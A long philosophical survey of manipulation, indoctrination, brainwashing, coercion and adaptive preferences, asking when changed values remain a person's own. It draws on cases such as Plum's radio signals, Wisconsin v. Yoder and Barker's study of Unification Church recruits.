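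Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent fatality rate, and few of them would notice the effect of the wording. But nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. Perhaps the manipulator hides his intention instead, as Radim Belohrad proposes. That doesn't fit nagging either, since the parents of a teenager who nags for a new phone know what the teenager is trying to get.

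Defining manipulation as trickery accounts better for guilt trips. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, holds that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals they can fall short of, and defines manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's attitudes fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is fixed on something that matters little to the choice at hand. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. The definition also explains why making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulative if her plans are seriously wrong.

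Other philosophers describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Most people who write about pressure think it is only one form of manipulation. Noggle has recently tried to give a single account of pressure and trickery by arguing that both induce mistakes, since people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgment. But the patient may have sensibly judged that keeping his doctor's goodwill was a good enough reason to take the drug.

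Pressure of this kind is the least relevant to changes of *value*. A parent who gives in to nagging buys the phone without coming to care about phones. Joel Rudinow describes a malingerer who convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The officer takes him to a hospital, where the psychiatrist sees through the act, but the rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The malingerer has manipulated both of them in the ordinary sense, but he has changed only the officer's mind.

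Trickery is more relevant, but it is unclear when a value is faulty. A realist can say that it is faulty to value something worthless. An idealizing subjectivist first has to know which process of reflection to trust, and we wanted a definition of manipulation partly to answer that question. Noggle (1996) avoided this difficulty by defining a manipulator as someone who tries to give people attitudes that he himself considers faulty. On that view, if the leader of Elsa's cult sincerely thinks jazz is the highest good, he does not manipulate her by making her believe it too. An objective standard would avoid this result, but it might count a sincere preacher with a false creed as manipulating everyone he converts.

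### Advertising, seduction, a speech and a story

Cigarette advertisements featuring the Marlboro man linked smoking with a cowboy's vitality. The company was obviously trying to sell cigarettes, and it put no pressure on anyone to buy them. The best reason to call the advertisements manipulative is that they encouraged people to associate vitality with a product that causes lung cancer, which is a kind of trickery. An advertisement that accurately states a car's price and fuel consumption doesn't trick people in this way, although the manufacturer may have picked those facts because the others are less flattering. John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man assailed by demons that give him a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for chamber pots. Advertising would seriously threaten people's values if it could do that, but the philosopher Michael Phillips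 gathered a large body of empirical evidence and concluded that critics vastly overestimate its power.

Seduction is harder to classify. Sarah Buss argues that courtship often involves, and may even require, a good deal of manipulation and deception, and that people who govern their own lives would not necessarily want to be spared it. But the methods differ. A man who books a candlelit restaurant is relying on a non-rational influence, but his date can see the candles. If he sulks until she agrees to meet again, he is putting pressure on her. If he pretends to share her passion for Schubert, he is giving her a false belief. Discovering the pretence may well make her wonder whether she ever loved *him*, but learning that the candles had helped normally would not.

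Suppose a speaker moves a crowd to tears by truthfully describing a famine. This does not seem to be manipulation, even though she appeals to emotion, because grief is a fitting response to a famine. Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion are stricter about the speaker than Noggle's, because they forbid appeals to emotions she does not share. If she has given the speech a hundred times and no longer feels anything, she breaks Dowding's rule, but the crowd's grief is as fitting as it was the first time. Her coldness may be a reason to think less of her, but it gives her listeners no reason to disown what they have come to care about.

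A charity's fundraiser might also tell only the truth but always describe the same appealing orphan, out of thousands of children the charity has helped, because he knows that story makes people give. Donors don't hear the stories he leaves out, just as Bob didn't hear the facts about fetal development that Anna kept from him. Noggle's standard for attention seems the most useful one here. The story draws attention to something that deserves it if the orphan's case is typical, but it distracts donors from what they most need to know if the charity spends most of its money on office furniture.

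### Whether it would have worked with any message

Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason suits him as well as a good one if it works. Her account fits the test of whether a method would have worked with any message. That test counts against the orator who could have convinced his crowd of anything, and it has the advantage of needing no standard for faulty values.

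The test makes sense for ordinary factual beliefs, because someone who can convince people of anything will convince them of falsehoods as easily as truths, so his success is no evidence that he was right. This reasoning does not carry over to values if there is no independent truth about value for the orator to get wrong. Idealizing subjectivists could say instead that the crowd's own judgment had no effect on the result, but then that lack of effect is what matters, and the test is only a rough sign of it.

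The test is also too broad, since it catches people's attachment to their home towns. That attachment depends partly on the town, because a child who is miserable there may grow up hating it, but thousands of other towns would have produced the same attachment. Perhaps this bothers few people because loving a town does not involve thinking it better than others. A man who believes his town is objectively the finest on earth has more reason to be embarrassed when he notices that nearly everyone who agrees was born there. So where the test does seem to work for values, it may be working as a version of the reliability objection.

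The test is also too permissive, since the novel that turns altruists into egoists passes it. A machine that produces intense bliss raises a similar problem. Suppose people who use it regularly come to think that time in the machine is the highest good, including people who used to care more about other things than about pleasure. It works through strong reward signals in the brain, which are the same in kind as those from travel, good food or romantic love. These people could be learning how good such experiences are, or they could be developing an addiction that they are glad to have.

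It's unclear what the machine's "message" is. If it is the bliss, the machine passes the test, because a machine that produced mild boredom would convert nobody. But the bliss could also be the method. Equally intense pleasure attached to stamp collecting might have made the same people live for stamps, and if so, the machine fails. Unfortunately, the love of good food then fails too, since people acquire it through similar rewards.

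The other definitions do not settle these cases either. Nobody tricks or pressures the novel's readers, and they are free to think about what they read. The answer depends on whether the thing that changes their minds bears on how they should live. An egoist will say that the book finally made her see the appeal of her own life, while an altruist will say that it made other people's lives seem less vivid than they are. A test that ignores the book's content cannot settle that disagreement.

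### Influence that nobody intended

Some defenders of *nudges*, which are subtle changes in how a choice is presented, argue that they can't be manipulative because every choice has to be presented somehow. The surgeon, for example, must mention either survival or death first. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that passengers in a crowded subway car inevitably bump into one another, but this doesn't entitle Jones to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. This is a good reply if the question is whether the influencer acts wrongly. But the rival misses his interview whether Jones shoved him or stumbled into him, and the surgeon's wording may sway a patient just as much whether or not the surgeon thought about it.

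Even ordinary manipulation may not require a conscious intention to manipulate. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to try to get one's way while being reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and this seems manipulative even though Joan does not consciously intend it.

Software can influence people in ways that nobody intended. A company might use an algorithm that tries out different notifications and page designs and keeps whichever ones hold users' attention longest. It could end up with a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out several possible responses: we could drop the requirement of intention, keep it and deny that this is manipulation, say that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense, or blame its designers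 for taking too little care. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influence that disregards whether the method reveals reasons to the target, and some philosophers apply this definition directly to technology.

None of these responses would settle whether Finley's love of jazz is Finley's own. A change that no agent caused is a more useful case for that question.

### Plum and the radio signals

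Manipulation cases come from a debate about free will. *Compatibilists* think people can be responsible for what they do even if the universe is deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Their opponents argue that a manipulator's victim isn't responsible for what he does, and that everyone in a deterministic universe is like the victim in the relevant respects. Compatibilists who want to excuse the victim must therefore explain how he differs from everyone else. On a *manipulator-focused* view, the explanation has to mention the manipulator. On a *bypassing* view, the victim is excused because he acquired the attitudes behind his action without using his capacities to assess and revise his values.

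Xiaofei Liu adapted a case of Derk Pereboom's to test these views. Liu's version, *Machine Induction*, is discussed at length in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* (De Marco 2022). In it, Plum grows up surrounded by radio signals that a machine sends out at random. Nobody designed or controls the machine. The signals act on his senses, shape his character and values, and prompt him to think in particular ways in particular situations. By chance, they do this so smoothly that he thinks like an ordinary person and meets all the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. Under their influence he plans to kill a man called White, and does so.

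If Plum is not responsible, manipulator-focused views seem unable to explain why, because there is no manipulator. Liu replies that Plum *is* responsible, since he does not differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe. Liu then presents bypassing theorists with a dilemma. If they excuse Plum because the signals bypassed his control over his own mind, they must also excuse ordinary people in a deterministic universe, and so give up compatibilism. If they hold Plum responsible, they must also hold him responsible when a person uses the machine to send the same signals, which is the verdict they wanted to avoid.

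De Marco answers that the two halves of the dilemma rely on different versions of the story. In the strong version, Plum's old values ruled out even wanting to kill White, and the signals suddenly replaced them, leaving him in the position Mele's condition describes. De Marco thinks bypassing theorists can excuse this Plum without excusing everybody. Determinism implies that people's values have causes, but reflection can be one of those causes, and people in a deterministic universe can reflect as often as anyone else.

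People sometimes acquire attitudes in ways that bypass reflection, but that alone does not excuse them for acting on those attitudes. In one of Mele's examples, Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him a resistible urge to snack about once a day, and he gives in about five per cent of the time. It would be odd to excuse Carl for those snacks when we would not excuse him for giving in to equally strong urges of his own.

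In the weak version of Machine Induction, the signals only prompt Plum's thinking, as a friend's provoking remark might. Bypassing theorists can say that Plum is responsible here, and would be even if a person had sent the signals. That is easy to accept, because people are normally responsible for what they do after a friend provokes them.

De Marco's reply defeats the dilemma, but many cases lie between the two versions. The signals might change more or fewer of Plum's values and leave him more or less able to resist. De Marco suggests that Plum's responsibility would shrink as the change became more severe. It could also return over time, once he has had a fair chance to shed the new attitudes, learn to resist them or fit them in with the rest of his values.

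The most difficult case for a bypassing view is a lifetime of weak signals, each easy to resist, that together lead Plum to murder White. If the signals are random, he seems about as responsible as anyone shaped by thousands of small accidents. If someone planned every signal so that he would kill White, many people may feel that he is less responsible. But a bypassing view implies that he is equally responsible in both cases. De Marco is unsure what people will think of the planned case, and points out that marketing campaigns already do something like it on a small scale.

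These views are about responsibility, but the same choice arises for ownership. If bypassing is what makes a value imposed, then a brain tumour, the side effect of a drug or a stray radio signal can impose values as thoroughly as the dean did. If it takes a manipulator to impose a value, they cannot, and a kind man whom a tumour makes cruel overnight owns his cruelty as fully as he owned his kindness, which is hard to believe. Suppose Beth and the strong version of Plum were changed in exactly the same way by a machine neither of them ever saw, except that someone was operating it in Beth's case. Only Beth would have someone to complain about, but it is difficult to see how this could make the new values Plum's own and not Beth's.

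### How people judge the manipulated

Psychologists have tested whether a manipulator's intentions affect how much people blame the person who was manipulated. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, asked 78 American adults to read about a government that destroyed its own country's farm machinery and food stores. Hungry workers then raided a village and killed innocent people. In one version the government wanted this to happen, and in the other it had caused the shortage by mistake. The workers knew nothing about the government's intentions in either version. Participants rated how much they agreed that the workers should be blamed. The average rating was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when the government had planned the attack.

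Another experiment, with 334 people, kept the government's plan the same and changed only which village the workers attacked. The workers received slightly less blame for raiding the village the government had in mind (3.89) than for raiding a different one (4.27), although participants blamed the government about equally in both cases. In a later study of 300 people, using four different stories, participants agreed more strongly that the third party "made" people act when it had intended the result (5.27 against 3.51), but they did not think the situation itself had more influence.

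These experiments compare intended human acts with accidental ones, so they do not show how people judge someone changed by a natural cause. The story also gives no reason to think the workers' values change, since hunger is enough to explain the raid.

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tested the question more directly in seven online experiments of 480 people each. In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he jumps up and knocks over a table to kill a man called Cedric, as the tourist planned. In the contrasting version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather do that than be scalded. Participants rated the killer's moral responsibility,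 free will, blame and causal role from 1 to 7. Across six such stories, the average of these ratings was 3.52 with a manipulator and 5.74 with a non-human cause.

That difference is large, but the pigeon does not drug anyone, so the comparison changes two things at once. The later experiments separated these changes by adding one feature at a time to whoever or whatever started the chain of events. Being human, acting intentionally and foreseeing the killer's reaction made no significant difference to the ratings. Three other features lowered them. The table gives the average rating for a killer who intended the death.

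| What the experiment added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The first person intends the killer's action | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| The first person also intends the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| The first person causes the killing by bypassing the killer's normal reasoning, instead of by changing his surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Bypassing therefore had by far the largest effect, and the killer's average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only with bypassing. In some of the experiments, Murray and Lombrozo also found that participants held the *first* person less responsible when the killer intended the death too, although the killer could not have influenced what the first person had already done. So when people seem to excuse someone for having been manipulated, part of the effect may come from a general tendency to hold people less responsible when someone else intended the same result.

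None of the seven experiments included bypassing without a manipulator, such as a pill that falls into the coffee by accident. The nearest evidence is a 2013 study by Adam Feltz, which Murray and Lombrozo describe. Feltz found that people excused a man significantly less when a brain tumour had produced his desires than when another person had deliberately produced them. The average rating implied that he was not responsible only in the case of direct, intentional manipulation. Together, the results suggest that most people give weight to both bypassing and the manipulator, and that neither philosophical view matches ordinary opinion exactly.

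Ordinary opinion could be mistaken about this, but Murray and Lombrozo's explanation of their results suggests one way a manipulator might really matter. People who intend a result tend to bring it about even when circumstances change. Romeo will look for a way around a wall that separates him from Juliet, whereas iron filings won't move around a card that separates them from a magnet. Similarly, if Beth had begun to doubt her new values, the dean could have sent the brainwashers back. A random signal would not respond to Plum's doubts, so he would have a better chance of acting on them. A manipulator can therefore leave a person less able to correct course than a blind force usually does, even when both cause the same initial change.

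## Indoctrination and how it differs from upbringing

Beth already had values when the dean interfered, so we can say the dean's brainwashers overrode them, but a small child has almost none to override. Parents and teachers supply a child's first values, and most people think some ways of doing this are ordinary upbringing while others are indoctrination. This difference is harder to explain than the wrong done to Beth, because the child has no earlier self who would have objected.

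English speakers used "indoctrination" as a neutral synonym for "education" until a decade or two into the twentieth century, according to Lang's *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project* (2007). In 1909 the American educator Ellwood Cubberley wrote approvingly of implanting "the Anglo-Saxon conception of righteousness, law and order" in immigrants' children. John Dewey's progressive education movement then gave the word its negative meaning, because implanting ideas conflicted with the movement's ideal of pupils who judge for themselves. Lang suspects that later philosophers defined indoctrination to serve this liberal ideal. If so, we should check that we don't use the concept to condemn religious schools for something we would excuse in secular ones.

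### Four criteria

Philosophers of education have tried to identify indoctrination by what teachers teach, how they teach it, what they intend, and how their pupils hold the resulting beliefs. Huttunen (2016), in *Habermas and the Problem of Indoctrination*, credits this fourfold classification to Ivan Snook's 1972 book on the subject.

Antony Flew thought that whether teaching counts as indoctrination depends partly on its content. His main example was Roman Catholic schools, which in his view existed to instil doctrines that nobody could show to be true. Beddor (2023), in *What Is Indoctrination?*, answers with an imaginary Darwinist re-education centre. Guards make the inmates recite *The Origin of Species* every day, play them *The Descent of Man* over loudspeakers at night, and send anyone who asks a question to scrub the latrines. After two years the inmates are fervent Darwinists.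 This is plainly indoctrination, even though the theory of evolution is neither a religion nor a political creed and the evidence for it is excellent. A content criterion can also count too much as indoctrination. Ranalli (2022), in *Indoctrination*, points out that a civics class promoting democracy teaches an ideology. If we count only false or unjustified ideologies, we have to settle which ones those are before we can identify any indoctrination.

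The camp's methods are a more obvious problem than its reading list. A method criterion could define indoctrination as getting people to believe things without enabling them to assess those things rationally. But this would include drilling children in the multiplication tables, which R. M. Hare denied is indoctrination. The criterion also misses some of the worst cases, in which pupils may learn to argue very well, but only for one side. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena, whom Ranalli quotes, observe that flagrant indoctrinators often teach chains of reasoning, including standard replies to heretics.

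Snook defined indoctrination as teaching with the intention that pupils believe something regardless of the evidence. Beddor's counterexample is Mark, a Marxist who teaches political philosophy. Mark isn't trying to indoctrinate anyone, but he glosses over the problems with Marxism, presents its rivals unfavourably and subtly mocks students who criticize it. His students may well end up indoctrinated. Snook tried to cover such cases by widening "intends" to include whatever a person ought to foresee. In this sense, a man who practises the trumpet in a block of flats at two in the morning intends to disturb his neighbours. But it seems more accurate to call both him and Mark culpably careless.

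The remaining way to distinguish indoctrination from upbringing is by its outcome. Callan and Arena hold that indoctrination produces closed-minded belief, in which someone is too emotionally attached to the truth of her belief to be able or willing to give due regard to reasons for a contrary one. Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, thinks the basic fault is a "non-evidential style of belief", of which closed-mindedness is only one form. The two accounts differ on pupils whose teacher has made them so credulous and lazy that they accept whatever he tells them. These pupils are not closed-minded, since they would presumably change their minds as soon as another authority contradicted him. Siegel counts them as indoctrinated but admits to conflicting intuitions. His view seems to fit the ownership objection better, because a credulous pupil has no more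 control over what she believes than a closed-minded one does.

A bad outcome isn't enough by itself. Beddor imagines a palaeontology teacher who reviews the evidence that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs, answers every question and considers alternatives. One student, Fred, ignores all this and believes the theory dogmatically because he thinks it's a cool idea. The teacher has not indoctrinated Fred. So Beddor adds a condition about the teaching itself. On the final definition, a teacher indoctrinates a pupil exactly when both of these are true:

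1. The teacher brings the pupil to hold some beliefs dogmatically or without criticism.
2. The teacher's way of doing this regularly has that effect on people.

This definition handles the counterexamples best. It covers the Darwinist camp and Mark's class but not Fred's. It also fits what we found about manipulation, since a process can damage someone's ability to assess a value even if nobody planned it. John White defends the intention criterion and thinks it has the advantage of making clear why indoctrination is wrong. Hand (2018), in *Moral education and indoctrination*, replies that it is just as easy to see what is wrong with teaching that accidentally stops people thinking for themselves.

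Two difficulties remain. First, dogmatism is sometimes harmless. Ranalli describes children who learn that the earth is round and dismiss flat-earth theories without having heard the arguments for them. If that is indoctrination, it doesn't support the reliability objection, because schools have good evidence for what they teach about the earth. Second, a method's tendency to close minds depends on its surroundings. A sermon that closes the mind of a child who hears nothing else may do little to one whose neighbours all disagree with it. *Indoctrination and Social Context* (2017) therefore looks at a system of people in authority who together produce or reinforce closed-mindedness, and Ranalli (2025), in *The Philosophy of Indoctrination*, counts institutions and technological systems among the possible sources. On these views, a child might grow up indoctrinated even though no single parent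 or teacher did anything very objectionable.

### Values that come before reasons

All children receive values before they can assess them. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Sonia Maria Pavel asks what it would mean for second graders to be suitably open-minded about the flag on their classroom wall. A teacher in Idaho received a reprimand for partisanship after putting up a sign that read "Everyone is welcome here", with a drawing of raised hands in different skin tones. Bare walls would also shape the pupils in some way. The problem doesn't end with childhood. Pavel writes that her decision to pursue philosophy probably had more to do with being impressed by Socrates at an impressionable age than with any argument for the examined life.

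A ban on unchosen influences would disqualify everyone's first values and the habit of thinking critically, which children pick up by imitation, praise and correction. Pavel concludes that trying to draw a line between education and indoctrination is a mistake. That seems too strong, since the Darwinist camp and the welcome sign can still fall on opposite sides of a blurred line. But she is right that no definition of indoctrination will settle what should go on the wall. Hand (2025), in *Does indoctrination still matter?*, rejects the claim that indoctrination is unavoidable.

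The usual reply is that upbringing is acceptable as long as it leaves the child able to revise what she has learned. George Sher and William Bennett, whom Merry discusses in *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs*, defend teaching honesty and fairness by example, praise and habit. Parents can use these methods to give a child the desire to act on good moral reasons. Once she is old enough to understand those reasons, she can act on them, even though her desire to do so has a non-rational origin. Merry agrees, provided the training doesn't prevent later reflection. Parents need not let a child try out racist views before teaching her that racism is wrong, because she can later check this against history and what racism does to people.

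Hand defends a stricter rule. He thinks parents can teach prohibitions on killing, stealing and lying without indoctrinating because a sound argument supports them. The argument is that people are roughly equal in strength, care most about themselves and those close to them, and compete for scarce goods, so a group without shared rules tends towards conflict. Where reasonable people disagree, he argues, a teacher can persuade pupils that a view is true only by manipulation or psychological pressure, and beliefs acquired that way resist correction. This is plausible for a contested doctrine that a teacher presents as established fact, but it fits other values less well. A father who takes his daughter fishing every weekend may pass on a lifelong love of rivers without arguing for anything or pressing her to agree.

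Beliefs acquired without reasons also probably don't always resist correction, since plenty of people abandon the religion or politics of their parents. This is a problem for the reply as well, because we can rarely say with confidence that someone has lost the ability to change her mind. Merry points out that even profoundly brainwashed people sometimes come to see their former beliefs as mistaken. The ability can also vary with the situation, as in Merry's example of a grown woman who thinks for herself everywhere except in her elderly parent's house.

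Pavel also worries that people apply the standard selectively. A closed-minded devotion to individual liberty attracts less suspicion than a closed-minded devotion to a church. Ranalli (2022), in *Closed-minded Belief and Indoctrination*, avoids this bias by testing whether the teaching includes "epistemically insulating content", meaning a clause that condemns anyone who seriously considers the alternatives. Parents who tell their children that only wicked people question liberal democracy would fail this test, and a devout family that treats doubt as a normal part of faith could pass it.

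### The open future and the Amish

Joel Feinberg thought children have a right to grow up able to revise their values. He argued that children have some rights they can't yet exercise, which adults must hold in trust for them. For example, someone who cut off a baby's legs would already have violated her right to walk as an adult, even though she can't walk yet. Feinberg called these rights, taken together, the child's right to an open future. According to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), he thought an impartial court should aim to send a child into the adult world with as many opportunities as possible.

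The standard test case is *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1972. Wisconsin required children to attend school until age sixteen. Three fathers from Amish communities refused to send their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, beyond the eighth grade, because they thought high school encouraged competitiveness, worldly success and a wish to stand out. The Court sided with the fathers on grounds of religious freedom. Chief Justice Burger wrote for the Court that the Amish already trained their teenagers well for adult life, and that those who left the community would have work habits that employers valued.

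Justice White agreed with the result but thought the state had a legitimate interest in preparing children for a life other than their parents', because some Amish children might want to become ballet dancers or computer programmers. He doubted that two more years of school mattered enough to outweigh the parents' religious claim. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court had considered the parents' wishes and largely ignored the children's. Only one of the children had testified about her own views.

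The ruling looks wrong by Feinberg's standard of as many opportunities as possible, but the standard has problems. Amish life is also an option, and it's very hard to enter for someone who grew up in Chicago. The Amish child and the Chicago child therefore each have options the other lacks, and deciding who has more requires a view about which options matter. Almost any serious upbringing also rules out some options, as when a child spends her afternoons practising the violin and so never becomes a gymnast.

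Feinberg's answer was to measure a child's options against her own natural tendencies, so that a bookish child needs books more than a gymnasium. This gives parents something to respect before the child has settled values. But many tendencies appear only if somebody encourages them, and nobody will discover that an Amish boy has a gift for physics if he never studies it. Millum, in *No right to an open future*, argues that there is no compelling case for a distinctive right of this kind, and that whatever is sound in it follows from children's interests or their other, uncontroversial rights.

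A more modest standard is enough for the ownership objection. A child needs to learn that other ways of life exist, be able to think about them, and have enough practical skill to leave. Under this standard, the dispute in *Yoder* is largely a factual one about what the ninth and tenth grades would have added. The standard doesn't require parents to be neutral, and an Amish child's values can be her own even though she would have had different ones if she had grown up in Chicago.

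### Reasons one cannot yet see

Adults also acquire values for which they had no adequate reasons beforehand. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. One of her examples is becoming a vampire. Suppose that all your friends have done it and say they love it, but can't explain why to a human. You can't work out how much you would enjoy it. You also can't rely on their enthusiasm, because becoming vampires may have changed their tastes. Paul thinks that having a first child raises the same problem, since a person can't learn from babysitting what it will be like to love this particular child, or how much of her present life she will still miss.

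Paul suggests that people can rationally make choices like having a child for the sake of discovery, by deciding whether they want to find out who they will become. This helps explain why a parent's new values seem to be her own, even though she could not have justified them in advance. But someone might join a cult out of the same curiosity. The difference has more to do with what happens afterwards. Some parents regret having children, and parenthood need not stop them from noticing it.

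Agnes Callard's account of aspiration gives the person a more active role. Daniel, who spent weeks learning to love jazz, could not appreciate the music when he started, so the value he now sees in it can't have been his reason for listening. On Callard's account, he acted on a *proleptic* reason, which rests on an incomplete grasp of a value and the expectation of grasping it better later. She contrasts aspiration with ambition, the pursuit of something whose value one already understands. A student who took up jazz only to impress a girlfriend would have an ordinary reason, and he might never come to care about the music.

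Aspirants resemble the willing victims of indoctrination in that they rely on other people. Merry mentions novices who want to embrace a teaching uncritically, even when their teachers would prefer them not to. Such a novice may dimly sense something good in the teaching, as Daniel did in jazz. Both may also have to discount their early reactions. Daniel's friend, for example, would have been right to tell him not to give up after the first boring evening.

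The test is whether any later experience could count against the value. If Daniel had still been bored after a year, he could have concluded that jazz was not for him. A novice who has learned to treat every doubt as a sin can't reach the same kind of conclusion, because she takes evidence against the teaching as a reason to try harder. This is another case of Ranalli's insulating content. So aspiration is a good way to begin but does not guarantee a good process, since a person can aspire to join a group that then takes away her ability to judge it.

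### What intensive persuasion achieves

Many people assume that captors or cults can implant values in almost anyone. The journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" to English readers in 1950 to describe Chinese Communist methods. It became famous when American prisoners in the Korean War signed confessions and made broadcasts for the enemy. The psychologist Edgar Schein, who interviewed prisoners on their release in 1953, described captors who separated men from their officers, used informers to destroy trust, withheld letters from home, and combined compulsory lectures with better treatment for those who cooperated.

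These methods produced much collaboration but very few converts. After the war, 21 of the more than 4,000 surviving American prisoners refused to go home. Some feared punishment for having informed on other prisoners, and most eventually returned. Signing a petition to get medicine or food, like obeying a gunman, shows little about what a person values.

The prisoners who went home left behind the surroundings that had kept up the pressure, so their recovery doesn't show what would have happened to people who had to stay. Elsa may go on loving jazz partly because she still lives among people who praise her for it.

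In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who had attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. The workshops were run by the Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies, and recruits were free to leave. Critics accused the church of brainwashing its guests with long lectures, constant company and displays of affection. About 90 per cent of the guests did not join. Eight per cent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 per cent were still members two years later.

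If the workshops had worked regardless of what the guests were like, nearly all of them should have joined. Barker argued that the outcome depended heavily on what guests were already like, including their hopes and earlier religious interests. Her figures are strong evidence against "brainwashing" in the popular sense of an irresistible technique. We can learn less from them about the few who stayed. A method that almost everyone resists might still bypass the judgement of those who don't, just as a fraud that deceives only one person in 25 is still a fraud. To know whether the workshops did this, we would need to know what the church told these recruits, how it answered their doubts, and how freely they could have left.

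Upbringing succeeds far more often than the workshops Barker observed. The large majority of Amish children, for example, choose baptism as young adults. Families have many years to influence a child, while a workshop lasts only a few days. If a high success rate were enough to make an influence objectionable, ordinary upbringing would be far more suspect than the workshops.

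## Coercion and unequal power over how values form

The captors in Korea got far more prisoners to sign statements than to adopt new beliefs, because a threat gives people a reason to comply without giving them a reason to change their minds. Yet whole populations now sincerely hold values that somebody once forced on their ancestors, so power must change what people care about in some less direct way.

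### Threats and offers

Most recent philosophy of coercion starts from an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes his account, one person, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing something if and only if all of these are true:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing it.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does it, P will bring about some consequence that makes doing it less desirable to Q than not doing it.
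4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do it.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

An ordinary offer has much the same structure as a threat. A travel agent who provides a holiday only if the customer pays also attaches an unwelcome consequence, missing the holiday, to keeping the money. We can tell the two apart by comparing the consequence with a *baseline*, the normal or expected course of events. A robber's proposal is a threat because people who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt, while the travel agent's is an offer because people who don't pay for a holiday normally go without one.

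The baseline is harder to identify where normal life is unjust. Nozick imagines a slave owner who regularly beats his slave and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Alan Wertheimer always uses the moral baseline. He counts a proposal as a threat if it would leave someone worse off than they ought to be, and as coercive if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in. This gets the slave's case right, but people must then agree on what they owe one another before they can agree on who is coercing whom. A slave who has grown up believing that owners have a right to beat slaves might not recognize the threat.

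Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, calls Nozick's view the "pressure" approach and contrasts it with one that treats coercion as a means of enforcing decisions. Older writers such as Aquinas and Hobbes thought of coercion mainly as rulers' power to enforce their will, by locks and chains as well as by threats. Their broader view is more useful for questions about values, because Nozick's conditions concern a particular act that someone considers and gives up. Nozick raised the case in which earlier coercion has made an act impossible and the victim no longer thinks of it, but he left open what to say about it.

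John Stuart Mill thought that social intolerance "roots out no opinions, but induces men to disguise them" or to stop trying to spread them. People who hide an opinion may hold it all their lives, but their children may never hear it.

### Wanting only what one can get

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to be worth having. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published 1983) uses the fox to introduce *adaptive preferences*, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can have. Elster was arguing against the utilitarian idea that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them. Elster also objects that if people's wants adapted without limit, every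 policy would satisfy them equally, and the theory would give no guidance.

A Buddhist who trains herself to want less might also end up indifferent to grapes. Elster does not object to this, because she chose the change and understands it, whereas the fox's preference changes without his awareness. The fox's change is a form of bypassing, and it supports an ownership objection. But that objection also seems to apply to much ordinary contentment. A man who dreamed as a boy of playing professional football may notice at twenty-five that he no longer minds not being good enough. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. The man's contentment passes this test, but the test has the same weakness as Frankfurt's account of identification, because someone with enough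 power to limit what a woman wants may also be able to limit what she approves of wanting.

Breakey points out in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen have a separate complaint, which is that a deprived person's satisfaction is poor evidence of how well her life is going. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in southern India for decades. The women there earned less than the men and never moved up to the skilled jobs, and Jayamma regarded this as simply how things were. Nussbaum judges her situation against a list of things that everyone needs, such as health, education and some control over one's surroundings. Terlazzo objects that this kind of account shows people only part of the respect they are due.

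Serene Khader asks for more evidence before overruling anyone. She counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. The last requirement has the advantage that it can be tested, for example by paying Jayamma properly and seeing what she then asks for. Khader also warns against assuming that deprived people have lost their judgement. A woman who always eats last may believe that wives should, or she may be avoiding conflict with a husband she can't afford to leave, in which case her values have not adapted.

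Jayamma has a grievance that the fox lacks, because someone decided what to pay women at the kiln, while nobody put the grapes out of the fox's reach. But whether a person limited their options makes less difference to whether their preferences are their own, just as it mattered little whether Plum's radio signals had an operator.

### The Mormon Church and polygamy

People can also start by conforming outwardly and end up believing. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that this often happens eventually and gives the Mormon Church as an example.

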